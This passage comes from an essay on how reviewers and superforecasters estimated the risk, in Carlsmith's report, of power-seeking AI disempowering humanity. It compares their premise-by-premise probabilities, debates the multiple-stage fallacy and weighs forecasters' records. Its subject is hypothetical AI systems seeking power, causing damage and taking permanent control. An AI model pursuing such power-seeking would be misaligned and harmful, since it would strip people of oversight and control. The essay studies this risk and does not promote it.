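With *b* at 10%, *c* at 40% and *w* at one third, the reviewer writes 20%. If two reviewers are equally affected, the gap between their published numbers is (1 − *w*) times the original gap. Readers can't work out *w* from the reviews, which contain *r* and *c* but not *b*. The reviewers' totals were still very far apart, so the pull can't have been overwhelming for all of them. One reader, commenting under the reviews, reported having "hopelessly anchored" on almost everything in the report, but still arrived at about 50%, ten times Carlsmith's figure.

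Open Philanthropy could have reduced the problem by sending reviewers a copy without the probabilities, collecting their numbers, and only then showing them Carlsmith's. The reviewers could still have criticised his figures then, and readers could have seen who changed their minds. This approach would have worked best for reviewers who were new to the report and hadn't yet read the public draft, and less well for someone like Garfinkel, who already knew earlier versions.

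## How far apart were the reviewers' probabilities, and did the six-step format distort them?

Seven reviewers gave a total below Carlsmith's 5% and the other five gave one above it. Soares's figure is almost four million times Thorstad's. The table below shows the credences that Carlsmith published with the reviews, from the highest total to the lowest. The numbered columns are the six premises, "Product" is the six numbers multiplied together, and the last column is the total that the reviewer stated.

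| Reviewer | 1. APS feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4–6 together | – | – | 77% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
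| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% without 6 | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
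| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The median of the twelve reviewers' totals is 2.75%, midway between the two middle totals of 2% and 3.5%. The ordinary average is about 17%, and Soares's and Kokotajlo's totals account for 70% of it. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives very small numbers more influence, is about 1%. "The reviewers' average" could therefore mean 1%, 3% or 17%. All three figures also depend on which reviewers Open Philanthropy chose.

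Some of the entries are incomplete or unclear. Wallace gave no figure for premise 6. His first five premises multiply to 1.7%, so his stated 2% only makes sense if he rounded it and considered premise 6 close to certain. Anonymous 2's answers are harder to interpret. Carlsmith couldn't tell whether the answer on premise 1 meant more than 99% or more than 0.99%, and Anonymous 2 gave no answer on premise 3. On premise 6, Anonymous 2 wrote a number far below 0.1%. Taken literally, this means that a permanent loss of human power to AI systems would almost certainly not be a catastrophe.

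Carlsmith marked that answer as a possible misreading of the premise, and it probably is one. Anonymous 2 may have been giving the overall chance of a catastrophe, without assuming that the earlier premises were true. In that case the reviewer's real total might be well above 0.001%, though still below 0.1%. This doesn't affect the median, which would be the same for any total below 2%.

### Where two reviewers disagree

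Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a ratio of about 108. Dividing Kokotajlo's probability for each premise by Garfinkel's shows how much that premise contributes to the ratio.

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment harder | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| 1. APS feasible | 77% | 30% | 2.6 |
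| 4. $1 trillion damage | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| All six | 44% | 0.4% | 108 |

None of the six ratios is enormous, but Kokotajlo's probability is higher at every step, so the differences compound. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, alignment difficulty accounts for about a third of the gap, disempowerment a quarter and timelines a fifth.

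The totals show only that Kokotajlo thinks a catastrophe likely and Garfinkel thinks it very unlikely. The probabilities for each premise show where the two could start a discussion. If Kokotajlo persuaded Garfinkel that premise 3 deserved 75%, Garfinkel's total would rise from 0.4% to 2%. Persuading him about incentives would raise it only to 0.46%. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel picked out premise 3 as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith, and it also contributes the most to the gap between their totals. But even if Garfinkel and Kokotajlo agreed completely on premise 3, their totals would still be far apart.

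Reviewers can also disagree while giving the same total, as Wallace and Anonymous 1 did when they both stated 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but his other numbers imply a 17% chance of catastrophe if they were. Anonymous 1 gave 90% for feasibility but only about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe if APS systems were feasible, mostly because of the 10% on premise 4. If APS systems were shown to be feasible, Wallace's estimate would rise tenfold and Anonymous 1's would hardly change. Wallace's estimate would then be well above Carlsmith's, which would rise to about 8%.

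Nine reviewers gave a clear number for all six premises, with medians of 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%. Most of these are close to Carlsmith's numbers, but the reviewers were a good deal more pessimistic about alignment difficulty. The medians multiply to 9.6%, yet the median of the same nine reviewers' totals is 3.5%.

This happened because different reviewers were sceptical about different premises. Aschenbrenner doubted premises 1 and 5, Garfinkel doubted 1 and 3, and Anonymous 1 doubted 4. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so one low answer makes the total low however high the others are. This isn't a bias, because an event that requires six things can't be likelier than the least likely of them. But it means a reviewer can agree with most of Carlsmith's argument and still arrive at a much lower probability than his.

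Thorstad is the extreme case, almost entirely because of two answers, 0.1% on premise 3 and 0.5% on premise 5. He was slightly more confident than Carlsmith about premises 1 and 6. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for premises 3 and 5, his total would have been 0.7%, more than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several people thought that the six-step format itself made the totals too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares ran, named this complaint the "multiple stage fallacy" and used a political forecast as his example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and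 gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Two more stages at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%, and he went on to win the nomination. Silver may still have been right to think Trump a long shot in August, since unlikely things happen. His 50% for each of the last two stages is more doubtful, because a candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than Silver had assumed.

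Yudkowsky used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is a well-known error in the other direction, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes a fuller diagnosis by Yudkowsky, which begins with the failure to use conditional probabilities.

If each credence properly assumes the earlier premises, multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six premises are true, so a wrong total must come from wrong numbers or from leaving something out. Carlsmith knew of the complaint when he wrote the report and acknowledged three ways it could apply to him: people may find it hard to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises came true, they may avoid very high probabilities, so that each extra premise lowers the total too far, and the conclusion could be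 true even if one of the premises is false.

#### Failing to condition

A small model with invented figures shows how much the failure to condition can matter. Suppose the world is either careless with AI or careful, and each is equally likely. In the careless world, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true. In the careful world, each has a 30% chance. Within either world the premises are independent. Before anything has happened, then, each premise has a 60% chance, and someone who multiplies six of those gets

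0.6⁶ = 4.7%.

The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%.

The two differ because each premise that comes true is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next premise more likely. Someone who properly conditioned each probability on the earlier premises would write 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. The 90% might look overconfident on its own, but it follows from quite modest opinions.

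In the same model, the format can exaggerate disagreements as well as lower totals. Suppose an optimist gives the careless world a 20% chance and a pessimist gives it 80%. Their correct totals are 11% and 43%, a ratio of four. If both forget to condition each step on the earlier ones, their one disagreement affects all six step probabilities, and the totals become 0.5% and 23%, a ratio of about forty.

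Different expectations about warning shots could explain part of the gap between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel. Kokotajlo thought that many people's optimism depended on expecting warning shots, or at least went along with it. Someone who expects plenty of clear warnings will tend to give lower numbers for premises 3, 4 and 5. If those three numbers mostly express one opinion, multiplying the ratios makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The table of credences doesn't show how far each reviewer had already allowed for this.

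In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that the future usually surprises people, so if events follow the first stages that somebody named in advance, that person was probably right about something deeper. The later stages should then become much more likely. Carlsmith agreed and suggested that the deeper thing might be a very fast rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in the world's response, or that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general".

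He also thought the argument was limited, because the difficulty of alignment is a technical fact with no obvious causal connection to when APS systems arrive or how well governments respond. The best link he could find was that all three questions test the same people's judgement, so if the pessimists proved right about one, he would trust them more on the others. But Carlsmith came closer to conceding on premises 4 and 5. He told Soares that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 because $1 trillion of damage and full disempowerment seemed more closely correlated than his numbers implied. Doubling his probability for that premise from 40% to 80% would by itself raise his total to about 10%.

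The question of distortion is sharpest for Thorstad's numbers. He gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, so his answer to premise 5 had to start from a world where he had been very wrong about alignment and AI systems had already done enormous damage by seeking power. He gave premise 5 a probability of 0.5%. This could be right if his reasons for doubting permanent disempowerment were unrelated to his reasons for doubting premise 3. But he had also wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, and that claim would have gained a lot of support in the world he was supposed to imagine.

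#### Avoiding extreme numbers

Soares worried that the report's numbers mostly came from a reluctance to give high probabilities. His rule of thumb was that if an argument has *n* steps and people try to look reasonably uncertain about each, the total tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, close to their geometric mean.

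He was right that the format makes high totals awkward to express. The geometric mean of the six answers has to equal the sixth root of the total, so a total of 5% needs an average of only 61% per premise, 50% needs 89%, and Soares's 77% needs about 96%. Anybody who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not therefore has to give six probabilities that look overconfident individually, while someone who is unsure about every premise gets a total near Carlsmith's.

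A reader commenting under the reviews argued that this caution is misplaced, because giving a premise 100% has the same effect as leaving it out, which nobody objects to. The reader imagined someone adding pointless conditions, such as that a collapse of the vacuum hasn't destroyed the universe. If people are too modest to go above 99% on any condition, adding ten of these lowers the overall probability by almost a tenth, even though nobody has learned anything new.

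There is some evidence that the rule of thumb doesn't explain Carlsmith's own number. His three-premise version came to 4.6%, whereas a drift towards 50% on each step would have raised it to around 12.5%. But this evidence is weak because he deliberately made the versions consistent with one another.

#### Routes around a premise

The six premises describe one path, and Carlsmith accepted that his total was a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI because other paths exist. Developers might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy, or systems that don't quite meet the definition of an APS system might seek power. In his reply to Garfinkel, he imagined another path, in which AI systems outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage", for example by running a successful economy of their own and getting to space much faster than humans. Humanity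 could then end up powerless without premise 4 coming true.

How much these routes add is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith would have added only a percentage point or two, and he told Soares that he didn't think the omitted scenarios made up more than half of the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe. Even if they made up half, his 5% would become 10%, still far from Soares's estimate. Lifland gave 30% for the six premises and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. That difference is also modest, and his broader category includes catastrophes in which AI doesn't seek power.

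### Fewer steps

Soares took his three premises from the shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix, which he thought only partly solved the problem. As a check, he also guessed probabilities for all six premises of the longer version, to the nearest 5%, expecting their product to be lower than his 77%. He wrote 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. The longer version lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was alert to the problem and used 100% twice. He thought his true probability was higher than either figure.

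Garfinkel had a more practical reason for wanting fewer steps. He found it hard to judge premises 4 and 5 separately, because $1 trillion of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic from a laboratory leak, or a bad policy that slowed economic growth. An AI system that caused a pandemic while pursuing its own ends would be a more alarming sign of what might follow than one whose advice led to slow growth. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. His 50% for premise 4 and 30% for premise 5 multiply to 15%, but he may have had no clear picture of the world that the 30% was conditional on.

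One can go further and use only two steps. Kokotajlo argued for giving pessimists at least a little deference, and Carlsmith sketched a similar argument in his replies to Soares. It asks how likely advanced AI is by 2070, and then how likely it is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the pessimists put the risk at 90% once APS systems are feasible. With Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility, a mere 10% chance that they are right contributes

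0.65 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 5.9%,

which is already more than his whole total. By the same reasoning, Garfinkel's 0.4% leaves the pessimists at most about a 1.5% chance of being right.

This is a useful check, since few people would say they were 98.5% sure a group of specialists was badly wrong. But it hides most of what a reader would want to examine, because the 10% has to stand for everything the pessimists believe about alignment, competition and human incompetence. It is not obvious how to arrive at that number without working through those questions. Carlsmith was also uneasy in general about assigning probabilities to other probabilities.

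### Asking what survival requires

Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by rewriting the argument in positive terms, so that humanity avoids catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible, if there are no strong incentives to build them, or if any of the other four steps fails. His numbers then give about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this didn't answer his objection, because a single failed step was still enough for survival. He noted that someone who gave each step a 50% chance would get a 63/64 chance of survival, or about 98%.

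Soares wanted an account of survival that also needed several things to go right. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. A person trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his numbers. He argued that the same cautious person would get a small chance of catastrophe from one list and a small chance of survival from the other, so the estimate could depend mostly on which list they used.

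Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needed all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. That seems a fair objection. If Soares's conditions are sufficient for survival but not necessary, then 22.5% is a minimum for survival, just as 5% is a minimum for catastrophe. Someone could consistently accept both sets of numbers and put the risk anywhere from 5% to 77.5%. Narrowing that range would require estimating the probability of cases that fit neither list.

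Lifland had a related complaint, which he explained with board games. Good players try to reach "win conditions", meaning positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. For AI, the final position would be one where safe systems are well established and nobody is going to create a dangerous one. Intermediate positions might include an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, or safe AI systems that help to catch unsafe ones. Lifland thought Carlsmith's premises led readers to ask whether some particular AI system would take over, when they should have been asking whether the world would ever reach a position in which no developer would deploy such a system.

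The difference matters most when there are many developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of deploying a system that could take over. Any one of them looks quite safe in any one year. Over 20 years, the chance that none of them does it is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 13%.

In this example, 87% is the correct probability for premise 4, though it would seem absurdly high to a reader picturing a single developer. Lifland thought people's reluctance to give high numbers was especially harmful in such cases, because the reasons for a high number were also hard to keep in mind. The example assumes that the danger continues at the same rate for 20 years, but reaching a win condition would prevent that.

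Carlsmith thought that estimating the chance of a really good future was too broad a task, because it would include human misuse of safe AI, disappointing futures with no obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that the report could have emphasised more strongly that humanity has to reach a state in which nobody deploys systems capable of disempowering it. Lifland answered that one could study which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are best. Carlsmith's objection doesn't apply to this narrower version of Lifland's proposal, which would have fitted into the questionnaire as one extra question.

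### Why Carlsmith kept the six premises

Carlsmith pointed out in the report that people who forecast the conclusion directly, or use very few premises, may overlook how many things have to happen. Showing that one method is prone to bias therefore doesn't show that another is better. Carlsmith even thought it might be worth expanding the argument into many more premises, to bring out requirements hidden inside the six.

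In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a forecast that someone will win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone judging this forecast should break it into parts, because it consists of several unlikely and largely unrelated events. He thinks every argument has some true degree of "conjunctiveness", and that the skill is to divide it into as many steps as it really has. Where several steps share a common cause, an author should make that cause a premise. In Trump's case, for instance, one might estimate how likely he is to be a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he is to win if he is one and if he isn't.

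Soares agreed that some arguments have many necessary steps and others don't. His remaining complaint was that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome with more requirements, when survival was the one that had more. Carlsmith thought at least two or three separate steps were unavoidable: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it. Reasonable people could be unsure about each for different reasons.

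Carlsmith's advice about common causes is good, but he doesn't follow it in his own six premises, which are roughly in the order the events would occur. Factors that would affect several premises at once, such as how competently institutions behave or how quickly AI capabilities rise, appear only in the discussion. Carlsmith seems to have noticed this, because he told Soares that he hoped to experiment with versions built around such factors.

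### Did the format affect the reviewers' totals?

The reviews can partly test Soares's theory. If the six steps push people's estimates too low, reviewers who also judged the risk directly should have given a number higher than the product of their six answers. Apart from Kokotajlo's, the stated totals roughly equal the products wherever the table has enough numbers to compare them. But the questionnaire invited a separate judgement only after reviewers had filled in all six premises, when it was easy to just multiply the probabilities.

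This agreement is much less reassuring than it looks, because Garfinkel, one of the people whose numbers match, was a little surprised by how small his own 0.4% was. In a comment after Carlsmith had posted the reviews, he said he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". He was open to the idea that having so many steps had biased him downwards, even if the argument does need many steps. Carlsmith said he was open to it too and was thinking about how to deal with it.

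Garfinkel's surprise doesn't show which of his two numbers was wrong. People work through an argument in stages partly because doing so sometimes corrects their first impression, and his guess of a couple of percent may have been the less careful of the two. But moderate changes to his answers would have closed the gap. With 30% on premise 3, 70% on premise 4 and 50% on premise 5, instead of 15%, 50% and 30%, his total would have been 1.9%. It's hard to believe anyone can reliably tell those two sets of answers apart by introspection, particularly for conditional questions about situations nobody has seen.

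Kokotajlo stated an overall probability of 65%, although his answers for the six premises multiplied to about 44%. He gave the multiple-stage fallacy as one reason he was more pessimistic than his premises implied. With 77% for APS systems becoming feasible, a total of 65% requires the remaining five premises to average about 97%, unless some of the danger comes by other routes. His actual answers included 75% for alignment difficulty and 90% for two other premises, which don't look low but were still too low to match his stated total.

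Three people compared a six-step total with a more direct estimate, and all three got a lower number from the six steps: 69% instead of 77% for Soares, 44% instead of 65% for Kokotajlo, and 0.4% instead of about 2% for Garfinkel. Soares and Kokotajlo already believed in the multiple-stage fallacy and expected this result, so their cases are weak evidence. Garfinkel's is better evidence, because the result surprised him and the higher number brought him closer to people he disagreed with, but it is only one case.

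Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had given Carlsmith comments on earlier work, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then about 4% after deciding he had been too low on premise 4. His result shows that someone can end up near 5% without copying Carlsmith, but it doesn't rule out the bias Soares described, which would pull anyone who used the same six steps towards similar numbers.

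Kokotajlo's direct estimate of 65% is about 33 times Garfinkel's 2%, while the products of their six-step probabilities differ by a factor of 108. The six-step format may have widened the gap, but they disagree a great deal even if their direct estimates are the better ones.

A cleaner test would have been to ask a randomly chosen half of the reviewers for an overall probability before they saw the premises. With twelve people the result would have been rough, but it wouldn't have relied on reviewers recalling what they might have said. Good Judgment later used a simpler method, asking each of its 21 superforecasters whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the risk directly, and in which direction.

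## What did a second review by 21 superforecasters add?

Most of the first reviewers had their own reasons to read a long report about AI. The 21 superforecasters who reviewed it next qualified through their skill at forecasting, regardless of their views on AI. Open Philanthropy's $231,000 contract with Good Judgment covered the review of Carlsmith's report and some extra forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. That is $11,000 per forecaster, including the extra forecasts and Good Judgment's own work.

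The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed that November. By then the forecasters had given their first answers.

### How the forecasters worked

Good Judgment solicited the reviews with almost the same questionnaire as before, and each forecaster answered it alone in September 2022. The public spreadsheet of results identifies the forecasters only by number. It labels ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts, but doesn't define "expert".

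Seventeen of the 21 reviews are public. The four forecasters who declined to make theirs public were all in the expert group. One of them gave one of the highest totals (7.7%), and another gave the lowest total above zero (0.000002%). Readers can see these two totals but not the reasons for them.

Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters added their own judgements. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts, so its headline figures come from more than 21 people. The first reviewers could argue with Carlsmith, but nobody arranged for reviewers such as Garfinkel and Soares to argue with each other.

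Carlsmith also made and disclosed a few changes to the spreadsheet after talking to Good Judgment. One expert had given separate answers for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. He also replaced several entries of 0.01% from a non-expert whose written review seemed to him to give different answers, such as "Well below .5%". Both changes look reasonable, but it is a little odd for an author to edit his reviewers' numbers.

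### Agreement up to a trillion dollars of damage

The table compares the medians. The column for the first reviewers uses the nine who gave a clear number for all six premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | First reviewers | Superforecasters alone, Sept 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS feasible | 65% | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 65% | 50% | 58% |
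| 4. $1 trillion damage | 65% | 63% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Median stated total | 5% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each of the first three premises, so their 1% estimate doesn't come from thinking powerful AI was further off or easier to make safe than he did. They were more optimistic about what happens once people deploy the systems. Multiplying their May 2023 medians for the first four premises gives a 10.4% chance of reaching $1 trillion of damage, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. The big difference is in the chance that the harm would then grow into permanent disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%.

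The forecasters disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. In September 2022 their stated totals ranged from zero to 15%, and their answers on premise 4 ranged from 0.001% to 100%. Five forecasters gave a total of 5% or more. The experts disagreed at least as much as the non-experts, giving both the lowest totals and the highest clear one.

Between September and May, the median total rose from 0.3% to 1%. OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period, but the forecasters had also talked to each other and new people had joined, so the published figures don't show how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT's release.

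### Why the medians don't multiply to the total

The May 2023 medians for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%, but the median overall estimate is 1%. This may not be a mistake. The first panel's medians didn't multiply to its median overall estimate either, because its members doubted different premises.

The product of the median answers to each premise can be higher or lower than the median total, depending on which premises each forecaster doubts. With two premises and three forecasters, for example, Ann might answer 90% and 10%, Bob 10% and 90%, and Cat 50% to both. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each premise is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%. If Cat changes both answers to 10%, the median total is still 9%, but the product of the medians falls to 1%.

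The product of the medians was three times the median total in September and about a fifth of it in May. Unlike Ann, Bob and Cat, who multiply their own answers correctly, some of the superforecasters stated totals that were very different from the product of their six answers. This could be another reason for the mismatch.

### The new question about multiplying

Good Judgment added only one new question to its survey, in response to the complaint about multiplying six steps. Forecasters were asked to compare the product of their estimates for the six steps with a direct estimate. Unfortunately, the question first described how the product might come out too low, so forecasters knew which bias to look for before they made the comparison.

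For 19 of the 21 forecasters, the stated total can be compared with the product of the six answers. The two figures agree in 14 cases, allowing for rounding. The other five cases are shown below.

| Forecaster | Product of six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

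The two largest clear differences are in the direction Soares predicted, but the experts may simply have interpreted the questions differently than intended. Expert 9 gave 10% for premise 6 but a total of 15%, which is impossible if the 10% is a conditional probability and the total covers only worlds where all six premises are true. Expert 9 may have included other routes to catastrophe or read premise 6 as a question about the overall risk, as Anonymous 2 probably did in the first panel. Expert 4's last three numbers (5%, 6% and a total of 5%) suggest the same misreading.

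Eight forecasters gave a probability of 20% or less to premise 6, that humanity permanently losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. Some of them may have meant it, but it's hard to believe that all eight did, so the 40% median for this premise deserves little weight. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of the May medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters also made forecasts about AGI, which serve as a check on their other estimates. They gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, they estimated a 6% chance that losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. That is close to the 8% chance of catastrophe that Carlsmith's original numbers imply if APS systems become feasible. But the superforecasters' own 1% total, divided by their 80% for premise 1, implies only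 about a 1.3% chance under that same condition.

Some of that gap must come from the later deadline, which allows another 130 years for things to go wrong. AGI is also a more demanding standard than an APS system, which only has to beat the best humans at some important tasks. Carlsmith accepted that 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems were technically compatible but wondered whether the definitions differed enough to justify such different estimates. The comparison is consistent with the six steps having lowered the total, but it doesn't prove that they did.

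### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith wrote that he had updated "somewhat" towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't moved him much. He was also unsure how far to defer to numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, so he had partly allowed for that. He was even less inclined to defer on premise 6, which he saw as largely a question of ethics.

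He did think that consistency required some movement. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. With invented figures, suppose he starts at 10%, expects a low result with 80% probability, and would go up to 18% after a high one. If *x* is his estimate after a low result, then

10% = 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × *x*,

which makes *x* 8%. He only has to drop by two percentage points, because he mostly expected the result he got. Carlsmith thought he would have expected low numbers, though he hadn't written down a forecast in advance. He also counted markets and academic economists as evidence against him, since neither seemed to expect explosive economic growth from AI as strongly as he did.

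He raised a point that makes his own remark about the written arguments less convincing. Two people can know the same considerations and still weigh them differently, and he suggested that good forecasters may have their biggest advantage in this weighing. If so, their skill might hardly appear in a written review, and a funder would have to use their past results to decide how much to trust their numbers.

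### The superforecasters' record on AI

Those results are poor for forecasts of how fast AI progresses. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to predict how well AI systems would score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from another company, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

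The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, had a similar result. In September 2025, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, scored the 38 questions that had answers by then. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

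More recent forecasts have missed too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

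Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

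Superforecasters have since moved their AGI forecasts earlier. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came by then, expected it around 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. In 2023 the superforecasters had given 40% by 2070. The definitions and the people differ, so the shift of 23 years is only approximate.

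### What is this record worth for 2070?

The 1% still has some value despite this record, because underestimating AI progress mainly affects premise 1. The May 2023 median for that premise was already 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase the total by only a quarter. The record is more damaging for some individual answers. In September 2022, five of the 21 forecasters gave APS systems a 20% chance or less of being feasible by 2070, which looks hard to defend now. But even if Expert 6 went from 9% to 90% on that premise, their total would rise only from 0.04% to 0.4%.

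Faster progress could also leave people less time to notice failures and respond to them, so a forecaster who had counted on decades of gradual improvement ought to raise their probabilities for premises 4 and 5 as well. How much to raise them depends on how companies and governments behave, and superforecasters built their reputation on geopolitics. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI have mostly been right about technology, but that their predictions about politics and culture have held up much less well. So a funder has some reason to listen to superforecasters on the later premises, even after their mistakes about benchmarks.

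Still, forecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years, and those records don't settle whom to trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so their overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk. One participant commented under Carlsmith's post that their group had hardly argued, which makes the tournament weaker evidence of what superforecasters believe after serious debate.

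Five of Carlsmith's six premises are also conditional, unlike most forecasting questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to conditional ones. The same doubt applies to people, and the odd answers on premise 6 suggest that even superforecasters can lose track of what they are supposed to assume.

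Waiting won't settle the disagreement soon. Carlsmith's original numbers and the superforecasters' medians imply nearly the same chance of damage reaching $1 trillion, so if it never does, that would barely favour either side. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mostly about whether people could regain control after that, which can be tested directly only if the damage happens.

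## Which faults did the reviewers find, and did the report change?

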